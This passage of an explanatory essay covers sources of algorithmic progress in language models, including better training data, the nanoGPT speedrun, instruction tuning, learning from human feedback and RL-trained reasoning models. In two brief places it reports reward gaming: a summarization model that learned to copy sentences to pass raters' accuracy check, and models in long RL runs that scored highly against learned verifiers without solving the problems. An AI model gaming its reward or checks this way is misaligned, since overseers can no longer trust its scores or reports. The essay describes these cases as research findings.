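None of these tests changed the training text. Patel and Han varied both the text and the model in their experiments for the Dwarkesh Podcast. They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then combined them in different ways to train models, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which was built with a trained classifier that selects text likely to improve a model.

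Measuring loss on a fixed text would have favored whichever training dataset most resembled that text, so the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They found gains of 12× from data and 3.7× from models, or 1.51× and 1.24× a year.

Even here, progress was uneven from year to year. The Pile, a later dataset, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because its patents, code and scientific papers are little help with everyday multiple-choice questions. One of the later model recipes also did worse than GPT-2 at the largest scale.

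Patel and Han consider the two kinds of gain mostly independent. Across all 49 combinations, adding a recipe effect to a text effect accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. But the compute gains don't multiply. The 2025 recipe and text together improved on the 2019 pair by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12× and 3.7× gives 44×. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall among model components.

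The experiment is also small, and the importance of data may depend on scale. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to help small models most, since large models can also learn from mediocre text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which the best new collection was worth 10×, but most older web collections were within 3× of one another.

Part of the apparent gain from better training text comes from repeating text less. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives an example. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, matched the smallest GPT-2 on a sentence-completion test with a model trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens. The original was trained on perhaps 100 billion, which suggests a 10× gain. But OpenAI had probably repeated the same small collection about ten times, and repeated text teaches a model less than fresh text. Gundlach guesses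 that better quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, was worth 2–4×.

Whatever their exact size, the data gains don't seem to come from a single insight. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that researchers can find many of these improvements by training a model on each version of the text, comparing the results and keeping the better version.

### Amodei's multipliers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2×, sometimes of about 2× and occasionally of about 10×. He guessed that the total was perhaps 4× a year, up from the 1.68× a year that his team had estimated in 2020. One gain of 2× and four of 1.2× would together give about 4×.

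This is far above what the public experiments found. Six years at 4× a year would give about 4,000×, compared with Patel and Han's 15× for models and data together. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho raises a similar worry about his own guess of 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so his rate implies a millionfold gain, but their designs don't look different enough to explain it. He thinks better data and innovations whose benefits depend on scale account for much of the gap, but he isn't sure the numbers add up.

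Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, argues that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. He estimates that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He thinks Amodei's description implies at least 3,000× over seven years. Better data, or methods that let models handle longer texts, could explain some of the difference, but he suspects that much of it is engineering that should be counted under hardware.

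Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed and then triples the number of chips. Data now has to travel between more chips, and utilisation drops to 40%. Engineers bring it back to 60% and report a gain of 1.5×. A forecaster who multiplies this by the threefold growth in chips gets 4.5×, but the company can do only three times as much computing as before. Gains from a new chip design can also be counted twice. If the chip does low-precision arithmetic faster, and engineers adapt the training method to use it, the saving might appear as both better hardware and a better algorithm.

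Utilisation figures from published training runs fit this account. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed 30% for a 2019 run on a single chip and 38% to 55% for large runs from 2022 to 2025, so the highest figure is less than twice the lowest.

Other replies count against Byrnes. One commenter pointed out that Amodei gave 4× as the current rate, not the average since 2018. Byrnes changed his wording but doubted that progress had sped up that much, because he expected the easy improvements to have come first. It may have, since MIRI estimates a rate of 16–60× a year for 2023–2025, although that figure includes post-training.

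The commenter who gave the utilisation figures also objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations while the field had produced more than 40, and listed many from recent Chinese models. Gundlach replied that most of these fell outside his paper, which covers 2012 to mid-2023. Byrnes, however, raised his own estimate from 3–5× to 10×.

Gopher, a model DeepMind trained in 2021, is the most difficult case for any outside estimate. The commenter found that it matched two open model families from 2023 on the same sentence-completion test with about a tenth of the compute, and the published method doesn't obviously explain why. Byrnes suspects the reason is the training text, which included about 20 times as many books. If so, a gain in Amodei's largest size category came from data rather than a new algorithm.

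Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source program for training a chatbot. According to Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat can now train a model that does better on a set of 22 tests for about $73. The cost therefore fell by a factor of 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests this could come from 6× cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better training text. He chose these numbers to show that his account is possible and did not measure them. The factors other than hardware multiply to 100×, or 1.9× a year.

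### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that records pre-training improvements step by step. Contestants train a small language model as fast as they can to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed text collection, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point in May 2024 was a 45-minute run by Karpathy that reproduced the smallest GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the best time was 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than Karpathy's run.

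*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), the contest's archive, lists the date and training time of each record. The table groups the 40 improvements from May 2024 to October 2025 by how much each sped up training, and accounts for a change in the timing rules after record 21.

| Size of step | Number of steps | Combined gain | Share of total log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× or more | 3 | 3.0× | 37% |
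| 1.2× to 1.4× | 2 | 1.7× | 17% |
| 1.1× to 1.2× | 4 | 1.6× | 16% |
| 1.02× to 1.1× | 16 | 2.2× | 26% |
| Below 1.02× | 15 | 1.1× | 4% |

The largest of the 40 steps was a 1.47× gain, below Amodei's 2× or 10×. But the gains were far from equal, with five steps accounting for more than half of the total on a logarithmic scale. Even those five overstate the size of single ideas, since some records combine several, and the largest came from four changes.

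The size of a gain is also a poor guide to how original the idea was. METR classified every record, somewhat subjectively and with the help of an AI coding tool, and gives the Muon optimizer as its example of a breakthrough. Muon adjusts whole matrices of parameters in a coordinated way, whereas Adam treats each parameter separately. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) reports that Muon later proved useful for training much larger models. Muon cut the time by a factor of 1.26 when it first appeared in the contest. Six weeks later, a contestant cut it by a factor of 1.43, largely by adopting a newly released software library for attention. METR attributes about 21× of the 31× speedup to shallow or moderate ideas.

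Later ideas had less running time left to cut. In *New Record*, ClassicLarry (2026) reports a method that gives the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens. METR rates the method as deep, but the record cut the running time by 5.6 seconds, or roughly 5%.

Progress was very uneven. The second record stood for four months. Then, between October 2024 and mid-January 2025, contestants cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 3.0. The record stayed close to 3 minutes until July, then fell by about a fifth over the next three months and by more than a third in the five months after that.

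The sudden fall at the end of 2024 came mostly from catching up, because Karpathy's program followed a 2019 design and contestants began by adding techniques that other researchers had already published. In METR's breakdown, techniques taken directly from elsewhere account for 6.7×, adapted ones for 3.0× and ideas invented for the contest for 1.6×. The annual rate therefore depends on the starting date. A gain of 31× in 22 months is about 6.5× a year. Gundlach instead spreads the reduction in operations over the seven years since GPT-2, with data and model size held fixed, and gets 1.6× a year.

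The contest is unlikely to produce a large step because its rules specify a small model, a fixed text collection and runs of a few minutes. Contestants would not have found the Chinchilla correction or anything else that helps mainly at scale. Some of their gains may also come from tricks that work only for small models. When the organizers scaled up their October 2024 method to 1.5 billion parameters, it was 2.5 times cheaper to train than the baseline, while the small version was by then more than three times faster.

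A second track of the contest, for a model of about 350 million parameters, shows how many small improvements can appear as one large jump. In January 2025, a single entry cut the record from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a 12× speedup. The entry scaled up the method that contestants had developed on the first track through 19 records, none of which sped up training by more than 1.5×. A company that tests its improvements privately and releases them together in a new model would produce the same pattern.

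## Instruction tuning and learning from human feedback

Improvements to pre-training help a model predict text, but a model that predicts text very well can still be awkward to use, because the most likely continuation of a request is not always an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, as if the first had come from a list of writing exercises.

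Instruction tuning and human feedback both address this problem in post-training. Developers fine-tune a pre-trained model, which means they continue adjusting its parameters with a much smaller set of examples.

### Tasks phrased as instructions

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) ran an early large test of instruction tuning at Google. They collected 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation, question answering and judging the sentiment of a review. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turn an example into an instruction. For instance, an English sentence and its French translation become a request to translate the English, with the French as the correct response. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture and called the result FLAN. The fine-tuning used about 250 million tokens, one ten-thousandth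 of the 2.49 trillion in the pre-training collection.

The researchers tested whether FLAN could follow instructions for kinds of task it had not been trained on. They sorted the datasets into twelve groups by task type, and for each test they trained a separate version of the model without the group being tested. Given only an instruction, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when the researchers used the best template for each, and on 10 of them when GPT-3 had a few solved examples in its prompt. Versions trained on the same examples without instructions, or with only the name of the dataset, did much worse. FLAN improved on its own untuned version in only three of seven tasks that already took the form of completing a sentence.

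Wei and colleagues also repeated the experiment at five model sizes. Tuning improved performance on unfamiliar tasks for the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for those with 8 billion or fewer. They suggest that learning the 40 or so training tasks uses up a small model's capacity, leaving none for the general skill. Instruction tuning is an extreme example of a scale-dependent innovation. Its compute-equivalent gain is below 1 for small models and above 1 for large ones, so a laboratory that tried it only on small models might well have dropped it.

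The threshold isn't fixed, though. A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh et al., 2021) introduced T0, which had only 11 billion parameters. The survey *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023) reports that T0 often outperformed models up to 16 times larger. T0 started from a different kind of Transformer, with a separate encoder and decoder, and its developers found that having many differently worded prompts was important. Either might explain why a fairly small model benefited.

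### Rewards from human comparisons

Instruction tuning needs someone to supply the right response. A request such as "write a story" has countless good responses, and people can usually recognise one more easily than they can write one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues faced a similar problem with simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). It was hard to write down a reward for doing a backflip, but anyone could tell a better attempt from a worse one.

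In their method, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score *r* that predicts these choices:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

If the reward model gives one clip a score of 2 and another a score of 1, for example, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the system towards behaviour that scores highly, while people compare new clips to help correct the reward model. Because most of the feedback came from the reward model, people had to look at less than 1% of the system's behaviour. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a new skill.

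Christiano and colleagues cite research on learning from human ratings and rankings going back to 2011, and describe their algorithm as following the same basic approach as two earlier papers. They scaled that approach up to deep networks and much harder tasks.

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Contractors chose the best of four continuations of a text. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model could write in a more cheerful or more vivid style, and people preferred its output to the untuned model's 86% of the time.

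The method worked less well for summaries. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model became what the researchers call a "smart copier", mostly copying whole sentences from the article. People preferred its summaries to ones written by humans, but not to the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspect that some contractors looked for copied text as a quick check on accuracy, and that the model learned to pass this check. They warn that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose choices trained it.

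Stiennon and colleagues returned to the problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), this time using Reddit posts. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), human judges preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summarization to almost any task that OpenAI's customers requested. They hired about 40 contractors and trained a model called InstructGPT in three steps.

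1. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and the rest written by the contractors themselves, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these responses.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from different versions of the model. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict which response in each pair the contractor had preferred, using the formula above.
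3. For about 31,000 prompts, the model from step 1 wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely.

In the third step, the quantity to maximise was

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*. The probability of that response is π under the model being trained and π₀ under the model from step 1. The second term penalizes moving too far from the step 1 model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training could produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

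The contractors then compared models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a good prompt with solved examples. Two of the researchers had competed to find that prompt, spending an hour each. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences, which partly answers Ziegler and colleagues' worry.

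The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Ouyang and colleagues point out that academic datasets consist largely of classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. InstructGPT looked much less impressive on academic benchmarks. Reinforcement learning lowered GPT-3's scores on several of them, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some ordinary pre-training into the third step reduced these losses but didn't eliminate them.

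Training the large InstructGPT model from GPT-3 took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations), or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself.

### The method and the release

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same method with some changes to how the company collected its data. The method was more than five years old by then, although ChatGPT looked like a sudden leap to most people. Each of the papers above had kept the method's core while changing the task, the model or the amount of human judgement.

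Customers had also been using InstructGPT for some time. Most of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues trained on came from people trying earlier versions on OpenAI's website. Those versions had gone through only the first of the three training steps, so OpenAI was selling part of the improvement before the researchers had finished the rest. But for most of the project OpenAI admitted users from a waiting list, and only 8.4% of the prompts in one of the datasets were chat.

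The jump that the public saw in late 2022 therefore came largely from open access and a conversational format, along with a newer base model, so it is weak evidence of how suddenly the method improved. The largest single advance in the method was probably InstructGPT's move from summarization alone to requests of every kind, and even that was a wider use of a technique that already worked.

### Converting post-training gains into compute

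Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put such methods on the same scale as improvements to pre-training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, they estimated compute-equivalent gains from published results rather than new experiments.

One of their conversions concerns verifiers, models that check proposed solutions to mathematics problems. Researchers at OpenAI had trained one verifier on whether the final answer was right and another on whether each step was right. Checking each step raised the score by about 8 percentage points. In the same study, a model with roughly 200 times as much training compute scored 20 points higher, 72% against 52%, with the ordinary verifier. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the improvement is worth

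$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

times as much compute.

Often the published results don't allow even this, and then Davidson and colleagues look for a small model that has the improvement and beats a larger one without it. They use the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound.

| Method | Gain | Measured on | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20× | Facts, mathematics, dates | 0.1% |
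| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26× | A set of language tests | None |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9× | Many reasoning tests | None |
| Verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26× | School mathematics | 0.05% |
| Verifier trained on each step | About 8× | Mathematics | 0.001% |
| Imitating a larger model's explanations | About 10× | A range of tests | 2.5% |
| InstructGPT | Over 3,900× | Human preference | 0.31% |
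| InstructGPT | Over 130× | Three benchmarks | 0.31% |
| InstructGPT | None | Many other benchmarks | 0.31% |

Most of the methods in their survey gave gains above 5×, and many above 20×, using less than 1% of the original training compute. However, some increase the compute needed to run the model. Picking the best of 100 solutions, for example, takes about 200 times as much compute per question.

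Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single figure. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does best, and many of the older models had an inefficient balance of parameters and data, which makes extra compute look less useful than it was. The straight-line assumption can also go badly wrong. It gave a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test for a Google model that was fine-tuned on mathematical text and used a vote among many solutions. The conversion divides an improvement by the amount that extra compute adds to the score, so when compute adds almost nothing, nearly any improvement looks huge. They give no figure for tasks that no bare model can do at all, a problem that also arises outside post-training.

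### What InstructGPT's preference scores are worth

Davidson and colleagues' 3,900× for InstructGPT is by far the largest gain in the table, so it is worth checking. The direct comparison is between a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters and an untuned one with 175 billion. Every size of GPT-3 was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so training compute is proportional to the number of parameters and the gain is at least 175/1.3, or about 130×.

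They get from there to 3,900 by multiplying two gains. They estimate that fine-tuning on written responses helped more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and that adding reinforcement learning helped more than a further 130-fold increase. The product corresponds to a GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters, which nobody trained, and multiplying the gains assumes that the first would still be 30× at sizes far beyond the data. A footnote in the paper multiplies 130 by 4 instead of 30, which gives 520. Only the 130× figure rests on a comparison between real models.

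Even the 130× figure applies only to which answers the contractors preferred, and reinforcement learning had trained InstructGPT to produce answers that people like them prefer. Davidson and colleagues accept that this makes the measure too favourable. Plain GPT-3 is also a weak reference algorithm because, as Ouyang and colleagues observe, making a language model bigger does not in itself make it better at following a user's intent.

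*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports nearly the opposite result from a different test, in which models had to remove offensive words from a sentence.

| Approximate parameters | GPT-3 accuracy | InstructGPT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

On this task, scores depended on model size, and tuning made almost no difference. The small InstructGPT scored 2.5% and the large GPT-3 scored 38.5%, even though people had preferred the small model's answers. A preference score can show that people would rather use the small model for typical requests, but not that it has the abilities that 130 times as much compute would have given it.

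The 130× figure on three benchmarks also has a problem. One of the benchmarks is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Davidson and colleagues report that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3 on it, but Ouyang and colleagues found that the same InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size. If both comparisons use the same scores, the small untuned GPT-3 must also have beaten the large one. The 130× would then reflect bigger models doing worse on the test, with no contribution from tuning.

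The gain from InstructGPT ranges from nothing to at least 130×, depending on the task, but a calculation of effective compute needs a single number. Some researchers conclude that these methods don't belong in the calculation. Gundlach and colleagues leave instruction tuning out of their accounts because it makes a model more useful without making pre-training more efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists human feedback among the changes that are "not really quantifiable". Excluding these methods keeps gains in usefulness out of the measure of efficiency, but a forecaster who uses that measure will miss the change that most users noticed.

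### New abilities or easier access to old ones

Perhaps tuning only made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use, and did not make InstructGPT 130 times as capable as its size suggests. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. Judges rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback in 65%. These are also preference scores, with the same limits as InstructGPT's.

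Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used objective tests instead. They found that performance in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning kept rising as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples. If 1,000 examples were enough to bring out all of a model's abilities, performance should have levelled off early. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

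Part of the disagreement came from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length, in bits, of the shortest program *P* that reaches score δ on task *T* when it can use a model with parameters θ. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the parameters. If a very short program is enough, the model must already contain most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute the minimum, so the researchers searched for short programs and reported the shortest they found.

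A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, the length of a short paragraph) was enough to bring Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72% on a test of school mathematics. Without such a program, the pre-trained models in the study scored between 3% and 30%. Most of the ability evidently came from pre-training, since no program could get more than 1.1% from an untrained 7-billion-parameter version.

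The same experiments also provide some support for the other side. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best score the researchers could get from the pre-trained version was 58%, which took a program of about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, the best score was 83%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues emphasise how much easier the ability became to reach. But the best score also rose, so either post-training added some ability or their search had missed it in the pre-trained version. It is harder to tell which because the post-training data included practice problems for this very test.

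Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read information from models' internal states, and compared the results with the models' own answers. The probes classified negated statements as true or false almost perfectly in all six model families, while several pre-trained models answered badly. Post-training fixed those models' answers, as the hypothesis predicts. The probes also did well at detecting whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but there post-training made the models' answers worse on average. Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changes how a model turns what it represents into an answer, and that this can make the answers better or worse. In some models, the representation of the statement itself also played a part.

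Other recent work mostly supports this view of the two methods. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) treats much instruction following, formatting and style as behaviour that the pre-trained model could already produce reliably. The studies reviewed in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggest that forcing new facts into a model during fine-tuning makes it more likely to invent things. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability that pre-training never supplied. That claim also covers reinforcement learning for reasoning, where the evidence is more contested.

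Whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities depends partly on how strictly one defines "new". *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as newly solvable only if the original model would never solve it in any number of attempts. By that standard, a model that goes from solving a problem once in a thousand attempts to nine times in ten has become more reliable but has not gained a new ability, though a user would probably disagree. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that preference training can even hurt a model that gets many attempts at a hard problem, because it concentrates probability on one preferred kind of answer when variety would help.

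Instruction tuning and human feedback seem mostly to have made existing abilities usable, and to have added some new ones when developers supplied a lot of training data for a particular skill. FLAN's failure with small models fits this view, since a small model has less ability to bring out. If so, part of the jump was available before anyone trained InstructGPT. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a good prompt alone improved GPT-3's preference scores more than a 130-fold increase in size did. A forecaster who tested GPT-3 in 2020 without such a prompt would have underrated it, and would later have credited the methods of 2022 with some of what pre-training had already achieved.

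## Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

Training on human feedback rewards a model for answers that people prefer, which are sometimes wrong. In mathematics and programming, a computer can test answers more strictly by comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program on test cases. Since 2024, developers have trained models on large numbers of problems that can be checked this way, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The resulting models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer and solve far more hard problems than the models they were built from.

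### How the training works

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3 and showed it no examples of good reasoning. In the prompt, they told the model only to write its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another.

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 problems.
2. A program gave each attempt a reward *r* for a correct answer and for keeping to the format.
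3. The program compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

4. The update made attempts with a positive *A* more likely and attempts with a negative *A* less likely, within limits on how far the model could move at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the format. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, their scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them. The model therefore improves only on problems it can already solve occasionally.

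Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly rose sharply.

Training made longer attempts more common, presumably because they were right more often, even though the researchers did not reward length. A Transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a model that writes down intermediate results can do more computation before it answers, and it has a chance to catch its mistakes. When the researchers doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, both accuracy and length jumped.

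Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a different pattern, produced by training a model with a penalty on thinking time. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again to solve more of them.

### From prompting to o1 and R1

Most of the ideas behind the first reasoning model were public before it came out. In 2022, researchers found that language models did better on hard problems if the prompt included worked solutions, or even just the phrase "Let's think step by step". Davidson and colleagues estimated that this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, helped as much as increasing training compute more than ninefold.

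Eric Zelikman and colleagues turned it into a training method the same year with STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). Their model wrote out reasoning for many problems, and they fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. When the model failed, they gave it the answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led there. STaR already selected reasoning by whether it reached the correct answer, though it learned only from successes.

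In 2023, OpenAI's researchers trained the verifiers described earlier, which check each step of a solution. They used the verifiers to choose among finished solutions, but not to train the model that wrote them. DeepSeek later avoided learned verifiers when training its models to reason, because models in long training runs found ways to get high scores without solving the problem. In February 2024, DeepSeek had published its rule for comparing attempts as part of its work on a mathematics model.

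OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares both models with GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, along with R1-Zero, the model from the experiment above.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
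| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Each company ran its own tests, so small differences between their results mean little. (Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%.) The gains were very uneven. General knowledge hardly changed, and people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for some writing tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes o1's scores on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles, as "only modest".

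R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. An early version trained this way scored only 59.0% on AIME, but more reinforcement learning brought the score back up.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training.

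### Ho and Berg's tenfold gain

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark score for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score, then divided this by the compute of the model that the reasoning model probably came from.

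The result for o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond was about 9×. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition questions, and on a mock version of AIME. They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both Anthropic models, assuming that the second was the first with reasoning training added. The results ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

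Ho and Berg call parts of their method "quite suspicious". They had few data points and had to guess which models were pairs. They also attributed all the progress between GPT generations to compute, although methods improved as well. This overstates the effect of compute and therefore understates the gain from reasoning. If the companies made unrelated improvements between the paired models, the calculation counts those as gains from reasoning, which overstates the gain.

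The choice of tests matters at least as much. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Models barely improved at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, and this training works best on such tasks. Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance than the Transformer on their benchmarks. Their suggestion is consistent with the 7× estimate for the Transformer, but not with Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolated 352×.

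### The cost of each answer

The biggest omission from the tenfold figure is the compute needed to run the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without its extended thinking mode, and turning that mode on multiplied the number by a further 10 to 20. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that the first reasoning models took about 1% more compute to train than their base models but about 30 times more per answer.

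Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to train a model and 100 to answer its users. Adding reasoning raises training to 101 units and answering to 3,000 if every answer uses long reasoning, for a total of 3,101. If the company instead used ten times as much compute for pre-training, training would take 1,000 units. Under Chinchilla scaling, the model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters, so answering would take about 320 units, for a total of about 1,320. The reasoning model uses less compute overall only if fewer than about four in ten answers use long reasoning.

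Developers had room to spend more on answers. OpenAI researcher Brown (2026) points out in the lecture *RL for LLMs* that training costs had grown rapidly while a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny. The extra cost also falls over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 30-fold increase in cost in about two years or less.

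Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking. Ord plots the same Claude data against the number of tokens and finds that the training gave only a small boost for a fixed number of tokens. The estimates differ partly because Ho and Berg's "training" half includes the effect of the extra tokens that the newer model wrote with extended thinking off. But Ord agrees that the training allowed the model to make good use of long reasoning, so the two halves can't really be separated.

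### New abilities or more reliable old ones

A base model that fails a problem on its first attempt may solve it on its hundredth. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is *p*, then for that problem

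$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

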